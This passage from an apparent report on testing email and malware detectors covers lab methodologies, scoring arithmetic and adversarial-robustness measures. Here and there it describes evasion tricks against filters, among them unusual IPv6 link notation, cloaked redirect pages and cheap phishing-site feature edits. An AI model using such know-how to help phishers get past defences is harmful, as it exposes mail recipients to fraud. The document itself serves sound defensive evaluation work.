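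Live feeds therefore contain little targeted fraud, and Virus Bulletin doesn't write its own examples. It also has no separate category for such fraud. Its phishing category requires a link, so a fake payment request without one would count as assorted spam. The message would also go to a test account with no colleagues, suppliers or past correspondence, so a filter that checks messages against a person's normal contacts would have nothing to compare it with.

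### The test of Microsoft 365 add-ons

Virus Bulletin's add-on test, VB ESA - M365, starts with the same kind of mail but removes whatever Microsoft's basic filter, Exchange Online Protection, stops. The test's filtering does not include Microsoft's Defender product, which many companies also have. Two add-ons, Coro Email Security and Elpha Secure, took part publicly in the first two rounds. Virus Bulletin ran the first round in May 2026 for a June report and the second in August.

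| Category | Sent in May | Passed by Microsoft | Sent in August | Passed by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam feeds | 25,610 | 108 | 93,734 | 131 |
| Phishing | 3,704 | 0 | 9,725 | 4 |
| Malware | 234 | 6 | 1,013 | 21 |

The test therefore used 131 messages from a feed of more than 90,000. Coro caught 96% of them, or 126 messages, and Elpha caught 94%, or 123. Coro got the higher award, which requires 95%, and Elpha missed it by two messages. In May, Elpha had done better, catching 107 of 108 messages, while Coro caught 99. Elpha's incremental detection rate of 99% in that round raised the share of spam blocked by the whole system from 99.58% to 99.99%.

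In August Coro also earned a badge called "Phishing 100" for missing no phishing. It had caught all four of the messages that Microsoft let through. If an add-on's true detection rate for such messages is *D*, and the messages are independent, its chance of catching all four is $D^4$. The exact 95% confidence interval extends down to the rate at which that chance is 2.5%:

$$D^4 = 0.025, \qquad D = 0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.40.$$

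So the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%. An add-on that stopped 80% of such phishing would earn the badge about four times in ten. Elpha had no false positives but didn't earn the badge, so it must have missed at least one of the four. The malware result is firmer because both add-ons caught all 21 samples, which puts the lower end of the interval at about 84%.

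Virus Bulletin had nothing to score in the May round because, by its count, Microsoft had stopped all 3,704 phishing messages. The lab sends each message through a separate Microsoft 365 setup for each add-on. It counts a message as stopped, and excludes it from scoring, if Microsoft quarantined it in any of these setups. The delivery records show seven phishing messages delivered to the inbox in the setup with Elpha and none in the setup with Coro. Microsoft had apparently quarantined those seven in the Coro setup but not in the Elpha setup, so the lab excluded them.

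The rule keeps Microsoft's inconsistency from affecting the comparison between add-ons, but it also removes some borderline messages, which an add-on might be most useful for catching. Virus Bulletin warns against using these figures to judge Microsoft's own filter.

### Attacks built in a laboratory

SE Labs bases its email security tests on reports of what criminal groups have been doing. Its staff build scenarios such as an urgent payment request or a fake login page, and make several versions of each by changing the spoofed sender, the attachment, the link or the password protection. They check the attacks on an unprotected computer, where a tester acts as a naive user who clicks on everything and enters whatever the page asks for.

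For BEC, the testers invent a small company with employees, clients and suppliers. Each organisation has its own internet domain, usually more than a year old because filters tend to treat new ones as suspicious. A vendor can ask for 10 days of clean mail beforehand so that its product can learn the company's habits. The testers then send attacks and legitimate messages at the same time, record where each one ends up, and check again 24 hours later in case the product has removed any.

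The score depends on where the message ends up. A product gets 10 points for keeping a threat entirely out of the user's reach, 6 for putting it in a quarantine that the user can open, and −10 for leaving it in the inbox. The signs are reversed for legitimate mail. The legitimate messages resemble the attacks as closely as possible, so if some attacks contain Office macros, some of the legitimate messages contain harmless macros. These messages are probably a harder test of false positives than Virus Bulletin's, which come from discussion lists and newsletters.

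The results for one product, Cisco Secure Email Threat Defense, show how much the overall figures hide. The 2025 figures are from SE Labs' *Advanced Security Factsheet (email)* (2025). The 2026 breakdown is from Cisco's own account of the test, and its totals match those SE Labs announced.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 54% | 77% (20 of 26) |
| Phishing | 99% | 100% (300 of 300) |
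| Social engineering | 97% | 100% (100 of 100) |
| Malware | 100% | 97% (58 of 60) |
| All threats | 96% (468 of 486) | 98% (478 of 486) |
| Legitimate mail reaching the inbox | 100% | 90% (99 of 110) |
| Total accuracy rating | 94% | 94% |

Phishing and social engineering attacks, such as fake lottery wins, make up 400 of the 486 threats. If the product had missed all 26 BEC messages in 2026, it would still have detected 94% of threats. SE Labs publishes results for each category separately. In 2025 it also gave an overall score of 88%, apparently the unweighted average of the four categories. A marketing department could therefore have quoted 88%, 92%, 94% or 96% from the same factsheet, depending on the weighting and on whether the figure counted points or messages.

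Some or all of the apparently large improvement on BEC could be luck, because the tests used few messages. If the 2025 test also had 26 samples, the approximate 95% intervals overlap, at 35% to 73% for 2025 and 61% to 93% for 2026.

The product also sent 11 of the 110 legitimate messages to the junk folder in 2026, after making no such errors the year before. It may simply have been using a lower threshold. Cisco correctly reports that the product blocked no legitimate email outright, but the false positive rate is 10% if junked messages count. SE Labs deducts points for junking legitimate email, so the total accuracy rating stayed at 94% although the product stopped more threats.

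BEC is a weakness of other products besides Cisco's. In SE Labs' *Email Security Services* (2023), an unnamed commercial service detected 89% of all threats but only 7 of 26 BEC messages. The same report covers a free mail server that used Rspamd along with other tools. The server stopped 54% of SE Labs' phishing, close to the 55% that Rspamd alone caught in Virus Bulletin's June 2026 test. But the server detected only 38% of all SE Labs' threats, while Rspamd caught 68% of Virus Bulletin's spam. SE Labs' threats included 100 social engineering messages, of which the server stopped 12. This suggests that much of the difference between headline rates comes from the mixture of attacks, though the comparison is rough because the tests were more than three years apart and used different setups.

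Artifact Security's plan resembles SE Labs' design, perhaps because Stefan Dumitrascu, who signed it, was SE Labs' chief technical officer in 2023. The plan lists five products, from Barracuda, Check Point, Darktrace, Google and Microsoft. Testing, in English only, was to run from 29 April to 14 May 2026, after a baselining period in which the products could adjust to the fictional company's mail.

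Artifact also aimed to measure whether, after a successful attack, a product can contain a message already delivered, detect an account takeover, and undo malicious changes to the account's settings. Those abilities matter a good deal in BEC because criminals often work from stolen accounts.

A public comparison of Microsoft, Google and three specialist vendors on targeted fraud would fill the largest gap in Virus Bulletin's data. AMTSO's *Artifact Security Email Phishing and BEC Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) lists 3 June 2026 as the planned publication date for this comparison, but no results appear to have become public by early December.

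Organizations other than specialist labs can also run crafted tests. In 2026, Sedat Dogan of the technology research firm AIMultiple sent 100 test emails through three products. *Email Security Solutions* reports that Acronis stopped all ten phishing messages in a category modelled on AI-written text, while Barracuda stopped none. Acronis caught only 44% of crude spam.

This small test is useful only as an illustration of how a product can do well on sophisticated attacks and badly on crude ones. The categories contain around ten messages each, one person chose every message, and a different configuration might have changed the results. Dogan calls Acronis's false-positive record "clean" because it blocked none of eight legitimate messages, but a filter that blocked a quarter of all legitimate mail would pass that check one time in ten.

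### What the AMTSO standard guarantees

Virus Bulletin ran both VBSpam tests under a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), and Artifact Security designed its test to comply with the same standard. Under the standard, Artifact signed commitments to give public notice of the test, analyse all products fairly and equally, tell participants about any known imbalance in the design, and disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest. It may charge vendors for taking part, but it can't charge them extra merely for being tested.

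These rules address real abuses. Notice gives a vendor a chance to learn before publication that the lab misconfigured its product, and disclosure lets readers see whether the winner paid for the test. But the rules cover only the tester's conduct and set no minimum sample size or difficulty. A lab can comply whether it relays spam-trap mail or writes its own fraudulent emails, though a product might score 99.9% in the first test and 50% in the second. Artifact's test has an AMTSO identification number and a public plan, but its results evidently didn't appear on the planned date.

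Disclosed arrangements can still affect the scores. In the add-on test, Virus Bulletin gives vendors weekly feedback that includes the messages their products missed, up to 400 in each category. Vendors can use these to improve their filters, which is good for customers. But later test mail comes from the same feeds, so a product may become better at filtering mail from those feeds than mail in general. Virus Bulletin stops the feedback during official test periods, so vendors can't use it to correct their products mid-test, but they keep any improvements they made beforehand.

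Artifact's rules carry a different risk, because vendors can comment on the choice of attacks and Artifact may then exclude a scenario before publication. Some exclusions would be justified, for instance if a scenario contained nothing that a reasonable person would recognise as fraud. But vendors have the most reason to object to scenarios their products failed. If several vendors object to the same difficult attack and Artifact drops it, their scores rise and the published rate leaves out a fraud that worked.

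Vendors can also keep their names out of published reports. The two companies in SE Labs' 2023 report cooperated with the test but didn't want to be named. One was a major email platform that let through most of the attacks. SE Labs writes in *Why Testing Email Security Is More Complicated Than You Think* that many services have failed to reach its standard, but a buyer who sees only the awards can't tell which.

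### Evasive mail and attackers who respond

Live feeds contain messages designed to get past filters. In August 2026 Virus Bulletin received a message in Romanian that posed as a bank's request to renew an online consent. Its link gave the server's numeric address in an unusual IPv6 notation, which simple filters may not recognise as a link to a known server. A German message about an unpaid invoice led to a page that collected details of the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting them. An automated scanner would probably have seen only harmless decoy content. Răileanu and Luca say many filters missed the invoice message.

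Testing with such messages shows whether a product stops them, but not how it would cope with the attacker's next attempt. Suppose two filters both block the Romanian message. One decodes the unusual notation and examines the page behind it, while the other has the page's server on a blocklist because somebody reported it an hour earlier. Both get the same credit, but if the fraudster moves the page to a new server, only the first filter still works. The test doesn't measure this difference, because the lab relays what the fraudster sent and the fraudster never learns how any of the products responded.

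Like Check Point's figure for crafted phishing, these results also lack a baseline, because Virus Bulletin doesn't send the same bank fraud email with an ordinary link. The sample may not have been fully working, either. When the testers checked the Romanian link, it eventually led to Google, either because the phishing page had expired or because the attackers had hidden it from them.

SE Labs comes closer to a controlled comparison, since it tests its attacks beforehand and makes several versions of each scenario. But its published tables combine the versions within each category, so readers can't see whether, say, password-protecting an attachment made a product miss it. The versions are also a static attack set, because the lab prepares them in advance and sends them unchanged to every product. SE Labs describes its targeted attacks as similar to publicly known ones in common use, so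 vendors have had a chance to prepare for the general type.

In Lowd and Meek's simulation, by contrast, the spammer kept changing a message and resending it until the filter let it through. None of the three labs describes doing this. The AMTSO commitment to equal treatment wouldn't obviously prevent it, but if testers adapted their attack to each product, the products would no longer receive the same messages. The lab would have to equalise the number of attempts or the hours of work instead.

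## How can a detector's degradation under attack be calculated?

To measure how much an attacker can reduce a filter's detection rate, a tester has to run the same malicious messages through the filter twice, first in their original form and then altered to evade detection. The tester also has to state the attacker's budget, meaning the limit on edits, queries, time or money, because a filter that withstands five changed words may not withstand fifty.

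### Drop, detection under attack and attack success rate

Write $D_0$ for the detection rate on the original messages and $D_B$ for the rate after an attacker with budget $B$ has altered them. The same counts give three measures:

$$\text{drop} = D_0 - D_B$$

$$\text{detection rate under attack} = D_B = \frac{\text{malicious messages still flagged}}{\text{all malicious messages}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{messages flagged at first but missed after alteration}}{\text{messages flagged at first}}$$

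An attacker has no reason to alter a message that already gets through, so a message the filter missed before the attack also counts as missed under attack. The attack success rate is then $(D_0 - D_B)/D_0$.

Take three detectors and 100 malicious messages:

| Detector | Before attack | Under attack | Drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 19 points | 19/99, or 19% |
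| B | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 5/90, or 6% |
| C | 70% | 69% | 1 point | 1/70, or 1% |

Detector C has the smallest drop and the lowest attack success rate, but it lets through 31 of the 100 altered messages, more than either of the others. Its drop is small because it caught fewer messages than the others before they were altered, just as a detector that flagged nothing would have a drop of zero.

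The choice between A and B depends on how much of the malicious mail has been altered to evade detection. If a share $q$ of it comes from attackers who use the full budget, A detects $99 - 19q$ percent of all malicious mail and B detects $90 - 5q$ percent. A is better until $q$ reaches about 64%. C is worse than both at every value of $q$.

Detectors like C do turn up in research. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked detectors of Windows malware with MalGuise, a tool that reroutes a program's internal jumps without changing what the program does. The undefended detector had an attack success rate of 12.9% and detected 70.3% of unaltered malware. Training on altered versions of recent malware cut the attack success rate to 5.1% and left detection at 70.0%. Training on altered versions of older malware as well cut it to 3.2%, the best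 result against this attack, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 31.3%. Multiplying through gives detection under attack of roughly 61%, 66% and 30%, so the detector with the lowest attack success rate was by far the worst of the three. (The products are rough because the researchers measured attack success on only part of the malware.)

Researchers also use similar names for different fractions. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) discards files that the detector missed before alteration, so its "evasion rate" is the attack success rate above. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also reports an evasion rate, but divides by all the files submitted. Detector C's evasion rate is 1.4% by the first definition and 1% by the second, though the second figure rises to 31% if files that needed no alteration count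 as evasive.

### Detection as the attacker gets stronger

Testing a detector at one attack budget shows its performance only at that budget. A few more edits might make no difference or might defeat the detector completely. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore repeated the test with increasingly large budgets and plotted performance against attacker strength. Biggio and Roli call this plot a security evaluation curve.

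For their spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. Each filter gave every word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a message. The simulated attacker knew the weights, which made the best attack easy to find. Starting with the heaviest word, the attacker added words that counted towards legitimate mail and disguised words that counted towards spam, until the budget ran out. Biggio and colleagues scored each filter by the area under its curve of detection against false positives, up to a false-positive rate of 10%.

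With no attack, the eight filters scored almost the same, so a designer relying on those results could have picked any of them. Their scores fell at very different rates as the attacker was allowed to change more words. A logistic regression filter that used 20,000 words did best at every limit, though all eight scored zero by the time the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words. The attacker's perfect knowledge makes this a worst case, but the filters can still be compared because all of them faced it.

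In that experiment one filter was ahead throughout. Curves can also cross, as in this invented example:

| Words the attacker may change | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 92% |
| 5 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |
| 15 | 40% | 75% |
| 20 | 10% | 65% |

Detector X is better against an attacker who changes five words but much worse against one who changes fifteen. Biggio and colleagues found a similar reversal in practice when they tested a network intrusion detector against an attacker who slips malicious samples into its training data. One setting of the detector was slightly better than another with no attack, but worse once the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data.

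A league table needs one number per detector, and there are two common ways to get one from a curve. One is the area under the curve, divided by the largest budget so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{1}{B_{\max}} \int_0^{B_{\max}} D_B \, dB$$

The result is the average detection rate over all budgets up to $B_{\max}$. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives X an average of 67% and Y an average of 81%. The tester's choice of $B_{\max}$ can change which detector scores higher, since stopping at ten words would have given X 92% and Y 87.5%.

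The score also depends on the units used for the attack budget. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, measures the budget as the number of bytes by which the altered program differs from the original, and some of its attacks inject megabytes. The first few kilobytes are a tiny part of an axis that long, so a detector that lost a fifth of its detection rate after 4 kilobytes of changes would get nearly the same score as one that lost it after 50.

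The other way is to set a floor and report the smallest budget at which detection falls below it. With a floor of 90%, X fails at ten words and Y at five. With a floor of 70%, X fails at fifteen words and Y at twenty. The winner here also depends on the tester's choice, but a buyer can at least see the floor and judge whether it is the right requirement. Publishing the whole curve is safest.

Any such curve describes one attack, so it gives only an upper limit on how well the detector would do against the best attack within the budget. In *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection*, Panum, Hageman and colleagues (2020) rebuilt WhiteNet, a model that recognises phishing pages by their resemblance to well-known sites. WhiteNet's creators had reported that it matched 81.0% of unaltered pages correctly, and 72.8% and 62.5% under two strengths of pixel-level attack. The rebuilt model started higher,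 at 87.8%, but fell to 30.0% and 24.6% at the same two strengths. Panum and colleagues attribute this to generating the attack from larger batches of pages, which probably made it stronger. They had also trained on a different set of websites, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

### Minimal evasion cost

Instead of fixing a budget and counting evasions, a tester can take each malicious item and find the cheapest change that gets it through. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, define the minimal evasion cost of a detected item $x$ as

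$$\text{MEC}(x) = \min \{\, C(x \to x') : \text{the detector labels } x' \text{ legitimate} \,\},$$

where $C(x \to x')$ is the total cost of the edits that turn $x$ into $x'$. The survival rate is the share of detected items that cost more than $B$ to disguise:

$$S(B) = \Pr(\text{MEC}(x) > B)$$

$S(B)$, another form of the security evaluation curve, equals one minus the attack success rate at budget $B$. Multiplying it by $D_0$, the detection rate without an attack, gives the detection rate under attack.

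Allagan and colleagues applied these definitions to the UCI phishing-website data, a public set of 11,055 websites. The data describe each site by 30 features, such as the age of its domain, and each feature takes the value suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The simulated attacker could only move features towards legitimate. A change that a phisher can make within a day, such as getting a free security certificate, counted as one unit of effort, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up web traffic, counted as four. For each site, a search tried combinations of edits in order of total effort until the detector changed its classification, so it found the exact minimum effort needed.

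The researchers tested four common kinds of model, with accuracies between 92.7% and 96.5%, on 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. The median minimal evasion cost was 2 for every model. In the results reported for individual budgets, between 22% and 28% of the sites were still detected at a budget of 2, and only 2% or 3% at a budget of 4.

They also asked whether the attacker needed many different tricks. The robustness concentration index is the share of all edits, across the cheapest successful evasions, that fall on the $k$ most-edited features:

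$$\text{RCI}_k = \frac{\text{edits to the } k \text{ most-edited features}}{\text{all edits}}$$

With $k = 3$, the index ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the model. For one model, the three features were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its forms send data. A phisher can change all three quickly, so the result, unlike a detection rate, shows which features a defender shouldn't rely on.

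Removing easily changed features made evasion harder only when no important feature of that kind remained. Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight features that mostly take weeks to change but include the certificate. The median minimal evasion cost stayed at 2, because nearly every evasion now began with the certificate. They then assumed that the attacker could not make the slow features fully legitimate in time. Three of the models became impossible to evade for 17% to 19% of the sites, but ordinary accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. The median was still 2, because it covers only the sites that the attacker can disguise. Reports of a median minimal evasion cost should therefore always include the share of items that the attacker could not disguise at all.

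The paper concludes from these results that robustness depends on the cost of editing the features and not on the type of model. It supports this with a proof that if a given share of items can evade detection through the single cheapest edit, the minimal evasion cost for those items is no higher than the cost of that edit. The proof is correct, but it takes the share as given, and a different model could reduce the share by putting less weight on the features that are cheap to edit. To show that the type of model doesn't matter, the paper relies on matching results from four models, all trained in the ordinary way and not to resist attack.

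The data are also old, and the attacker edited a table of features rather than working web pages. The edit costs are estimates. When the researchers doubled the cost of the low-cost edits, the median rose from 2 to 4, so it means little outside this cost scale. The concentration on a few features was less sensitive to the assumed costs, with an index of at least 0.8 even when they quadrupled the cost of those edits.

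Biggio and Roli object more generally to measuring only the smallest change that works. An attacker with budget left would sensibly use it to make the detector as confident as possible that the item is benign. A message altered just enough to get under the threshold might fail if the vendor lowered the threshold slightly, whereas one well below it would still get through. The smallest successful change shows how sensitive a detector is, but a security test should let the attacker use the whole budget.

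### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

A vendor can make any detector look more robust by lowering its threshold. Suppose that, at a high threshold, a filter wrongly flags 1 legitimate message in 100,000 and its detection rate falls from 95% to 60% under attack. At a lower threshold, the same filter might wrongly flag 1 in 1,000, and its detection rate might fall only from 99% to 90%. The drop has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 9 without any improvement to the model. A filter that flags every message would show no drop at all, because it would always detect 100% of attacks.

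In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) give an example of how misleading a detection rate can be by itself. They tested a word-frequency model and DistilBERT, a small language model, on 275 emails that other researchers had altered with automatic rewording tools. The word-frequency model detected 87.1% of the phishing emails and DistilBERT 90.8%, down about 12 and 8 points from nearly 99% for both on ordinary test mail. False alarms rose much more, from less than 2% of legitimate emails in ordinary mail to 69.6% and 75.9% in the altered set.

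Attackers don't normally reword other people's legitimate mail, so a company would not see false-positive rates this high. But the rates suggest that both models flagged most altered text, whether or not it was phishing, which makes a high detection rate easy to get. The altered emails also came from a different collection than the ordinary test mail, so some of the fall may be due to the change of source rather than the attack. Testing the original versions of the same 275 emails would have separated the two effects.

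The usual solution is to choose a false-positive rate, find the threshold that gives each detector that rate on legitimate items kept out of the test, and keep the threshold fixed during the attack. Li and colleagues did this at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and Ponte and colleagues at 1%. Some detectors can't be adjusted this way, such as the certifiable models in EXE-Bench. These models decide by majority vote and have a mathematical guarantee against small changes, which adjusting the vote could invalidate. Ponte and colleagues didn't adjust them, and relied on the accuracy part of their overall score to penalise extra false alarms. The robustness part doesn't penalise false alarms, so its scores for certifiable models aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

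Allagan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, which does not guarantee equal false-positive rates. Their accuracy and detection figures imply rates from about 2% for one model to 5% for another.

These false alarm rates are far too high for email. Microsoft promises a rate of 1 in 250,000, and confirming it would take about 750,000 legitimate messages with no false alarms. A detector that holds up well at a 1% false alarm rate may do much worse at the threshold a mail provider would use.

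### Comparing detectors on the same items

Li and colleagues point out another problem, which remains even when detectors have equal false-positive rates. The attack success rate counts only the items that a detector flagged before the attack. Different detectors flag different items, so each detector's rate is calculated on a different set.

Suppose that the 70 messages detector C detects are the obvious ones, and that detector A detects those plus 29 harder ones. Suppose also that 17 of the 19 messages A loses under attack are among the harder ones. On the 70 messages that both detect, the attacker beats A twice and C once, so their attack success rates are 3% and 1%. Most of the gap between their original rates of 19% and 1% therefore comes from harder messages that C missed even before the attack.

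Li and colleagues address this by attacking only the common set, the items that every detector in the comparison flags at the chosen false-positive rate. Every detector then faces the same items, so the rates have the same denominator. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) had used a similar rule, keeping only malware that all the selected antivirus products recognised before it was altered.

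The common set is also biased, because the weakest detector largely determines what is in it. It contains the malware that is easiest to recognise, which is probably also the hardest to disguise, so attack success rates will tend to be too low. Strong detectors get no credit for the difficult items they catch, and adding one poor detector to the comparison can change every other detector's score.

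The set can also become very small. Li and colleagues compared nine detectors, including the one that detected only 31.3% of unaltered malware. They had 1,337 malware files for September 2024, but at a false-positive rate of 0.5% all nine detectors agreed on only 54, so each file accounted for nearly two percentage points. At the loosest threshold, the largest common set in any month had 541 files.

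A tester can reduce this problem by comparing detectors two at a time, so that a third can't shrink the common set. Either way, the tester should report the common-set rate next to the detection rate under attack on all malicious items, which includes the difficult ones and has the same denominator for every detector. On that measure, A still beats C by 80% to 69%.

### Queries and transfer

For an attacker who learns by trial and error, the natural budget is the number of attempts. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* reports the average number of queries an automated attacker needed to find an alteration that worked. That average can mislead because it leaves out the files on which the attacker never succeeded. Suppose an attacker beats one detector on 90 of 100 files after an average of 50 queries, and beats another on only 5 of the 100, each after 20 queries. The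 second detector has the lower average even though it is much more robust.

The survival rate avoids this if the tester uses queries as the budget. $S(100)$ is then the share of detected items that the attacker has failed to disguise after 100 queries, so failures stay in the calculation. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) plots detection by phishing-page models against the number of queries in much this way. A tester can also report the median number of queries over all items, counting each failure as above the limit. With a limit of 500 queries, for example, the median is "more than 500" if the attacker fails on over half the items.

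The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how clever the attacker is. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of test messages, but EXE-Bench allows 500 queries per file. Allagan and colleagues measured the effect of a query limit by comparing their exact search with a simpler one that stopped after 50, 100 or 500 queries. For one model, 30% of the sites survived a budget of 2 when the attacker had 50 queries, 23% with 500 queries, and 22% under the exact search. Fifty queries were therefore nearly enough to match the exact search, though a site with 30 three-valued features is much simpler to search than the wording of an email.

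An attacker may not need to query the target at all. Transfer means that an item altered to evade one detector also evades another. For items that both detectors flagged in their original form, the transfer rate from detector 1 to detector 2 is

$$T_{1 \to 2} = \frac{\text{altered items that evade both}}{\text{altered items that evade detector 1}}.$$

The rate may differ in the other direction. The rate matters to a company that runs two filters in sequence, because the second adds little if most attacks that evade the first also evade the second. It also matters to a vendor that keeps its product away from attackers, because they can practise on a rival's product instead.

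Ponte and colleagues saved every altered program, including those that had failed to evade their original target, and tested them on all the other detectors. They did this because the certifiable models were too slow to attack directly. They acknowledge that this may favour those models, since an attack designed for another detector is usually weaker.

A low transfer rate shows only that a detector resists the particular attack borrowed to test it. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 test in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov's most aggressive attack on a detector of malicious PDFs succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's complicated, nonlinear decision rule was protecting it. Biggio and Roli say the attack was suited to simpler, linear detectors. When researchers designed attacks for nonlinear detectors, those proved vulnerable too, as Šrndić and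 Laskov later showed for PDF detectors.

### Time to recovery

The measures so far treat the detector as fixed, but a vendor can respond to an evasion. Recovery time runs from the first successful evasion until the detector again catches a stated share, say 95%, of what it caught before. During that time, somebody has to notice the evasion and label examples of it, and the vendor has to retrain or adjust the product and send the update to customers. A vendor that counts only the retraining time will report a much shorter recovery than its customers experience.

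The harm also depends on how much mail arrives in the meantime. If $\lambda(t)$ is the number of messages the attacker sends per hour and $D(t)$ is the detection rate at time $t$, the extra misses come to

$$\int \lambda(t)\,\bigl(D_0 - D(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 messages an hour. One filter loses 80 points of detection but recovers fully after two hours, so 1,600 extra messages get through. Another loses only 20 points but takes 24 hours to recover, so 4,800 get through, and it does more harm despite the much smaller drop. Fast recovery matters particularly for phishing because campaigns are short. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours, so a vendor who takes a day to respond will often be too late.

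Resending the same evasive items after an update measures whether the vendor has learned to catch those items. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) describes a detector that, after retraining, caught all the evasive malware that had beaten it. The researchers then retrained the attacking model against the updated detector, which took much less time than the original training, and the new malware got through. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) reports the same pattern with a newer attack. Testing with only the old items would have shown a complete recovery, so a useful report would give both the recovery time on those items and the extra effort the attacker needed to evade the detector again.

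A detector can also recover over many rounds of retraining. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, followed Android malware detectors through 30 months of regular retraining, once with ordinary malware and once under attack. A test this long can show whether retraining keeps up with the attacks, but its results combine recovery with the detector's adjustment to ordinary changes in malware. Comparing them with the run without attacks helps to separate the two.

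### Testing whether two detectors really differ

When two detectors face the same items, many of the results are uninformative. An item that both detect, or that both miss, says nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the items on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the first detector gets wrong and $c$ the number that only the second gets wrong. If the detectors are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and

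$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Ahmed and Pourmoafi publish the counts needed for the 275 altered emails:

| | DistilBERT right | DistilBERT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model right | 151 | 25 |
| Word-frequency model wrong | 24 | 75 |

The models disagreed on 49 emails, so $z = (24 - 25)/\sqrt{49} = -0.14$. The $p$-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good, is about 0.89. The test shows no sign of a difference, but the models may still differ, because the approximate 95% interval for the gap in accuracy extends about 5 percentage points in either direction.

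The formula for $z$ is approximate when there are few disagreements. The exact test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that it is too conservative and misses real differences. They recommend the mid-$p$ version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided $p$-value. In 9,595 simulated situations with no true difference, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The rate for the $z$ formula exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations, though never by much. For the 49 emails, the exact $p$-value is 1.0 and the mid-$p$ value is 0.89.

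This comparison covers all 275 emails, phishing and legitimate. A buyer interested in detection would want to compare the models on the 163 phishing emails alone, of which the word-frequency model missed 21 and DistilBERT missed 15. Those totals aren't enough for the test, which depends on how many emails each model missed that the other caught. If the word-frequency model missed the same 15 emails as DistilBERT and 6 more, the split is 6 to 0 and the mid-$p$ value is about 0.02, which is fairly good evidence that DistilBERT is better. If the two models missed entirely different emails, the split is 21 to 15 and the value is about 0.32, which is very weak evidence. A benchmark therefore has to publish results for each item, or at least the counts of disagreements, as well as each detector's rate.

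McNemar's test still works when the attacker adapts to each detector. The altered messages will differ between detectors, but the tester can pair them by original message and record whether the attacker got a version past the first detector, the second, both or neither. The attacker must have the same budget against each detector, and variants of one fake invoice should still count as a single item. With nine detectors there are 36 pairs to compare, so at the 5% level one or two pairs would appear to differ even if all nine were equally good.

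## What makes an attack test realistic and hard enough?

A test can understate a filter's detection rate under attack if it counts altered messages as successful evasions when they no longer work as fraud. It can also overstate the rate if the attack is weak and leaves out alterations that would have beaten the filter. Both errors can occur in the same test, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

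### What an altered email must still do

An altered email is a fair test item only if a criminal could use it. That means it has to meet five conditions:

- The attacker can send it. A fraudster can choose the wording and register a new domain, but can't produce a valid DKIM signature for the real supplier's domain without breaking into the supplier's systems.
- It displays properly in the recipient's mail program, which may block images or remove some of the formatting.
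- Its link, attachment or reply address still works.
- It still asks for what the fraudster wants, such as a payment or a password.
- A reader would still find it believable.

Panum and colleagues derive similar requirements from a definition of phishing. They say an attack must impersonate somebody, induce the recipient to act, and take little time or money to carry out. Researchers can easily forget the last requirement in a laboratory, where they may spend a day on one message.

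Many researchers skip these conditions because they alter numbers instead of emails. Before a classifier scores an email, software converts the email into features, which are numbers such as word counts and the number of links. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which edit these numbers, from problem-space attacks, which edit the real object, such as an email. Problem-space attacks are harder because there may be no working email with the features the attacker wants.

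Suppose an attacker can evade a filter by cutting a message's number of links from one to zero. In the list of features, that takes a single edit. In the email, it removes the link to the fake login page, so the fraud no longer works. The fraudster could put the web address in a picture instead, but then the message contains an image, which the filter may also measure. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If $x$ is the original list of features, $\delta$ the intended change and $\eta$ the side effects, the altered email has the features

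$$x' = x + \delta + \eta.$$

The side effects can make the message look either more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask testers to specify four things: which changes the attacker can make, what the altered object must still do, how to check that it looks plausible, and which ordinary processing it must survive. The last requirement is in addition to the five conditions above. A filter may strip invisible text or convert unusual characters to ordinary ones before it scores a message, so an attack that relies on such tricks could beat the model in a laboratory but fail against the product.

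Attackers can still evade classifiers under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues satisfied them for Android malware by copying working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so the malicious functions kept working. With full knowledge of the detector, they evaded both a leading Android malware classifier and a version hardened against attack, in just a few minutes per app on average.

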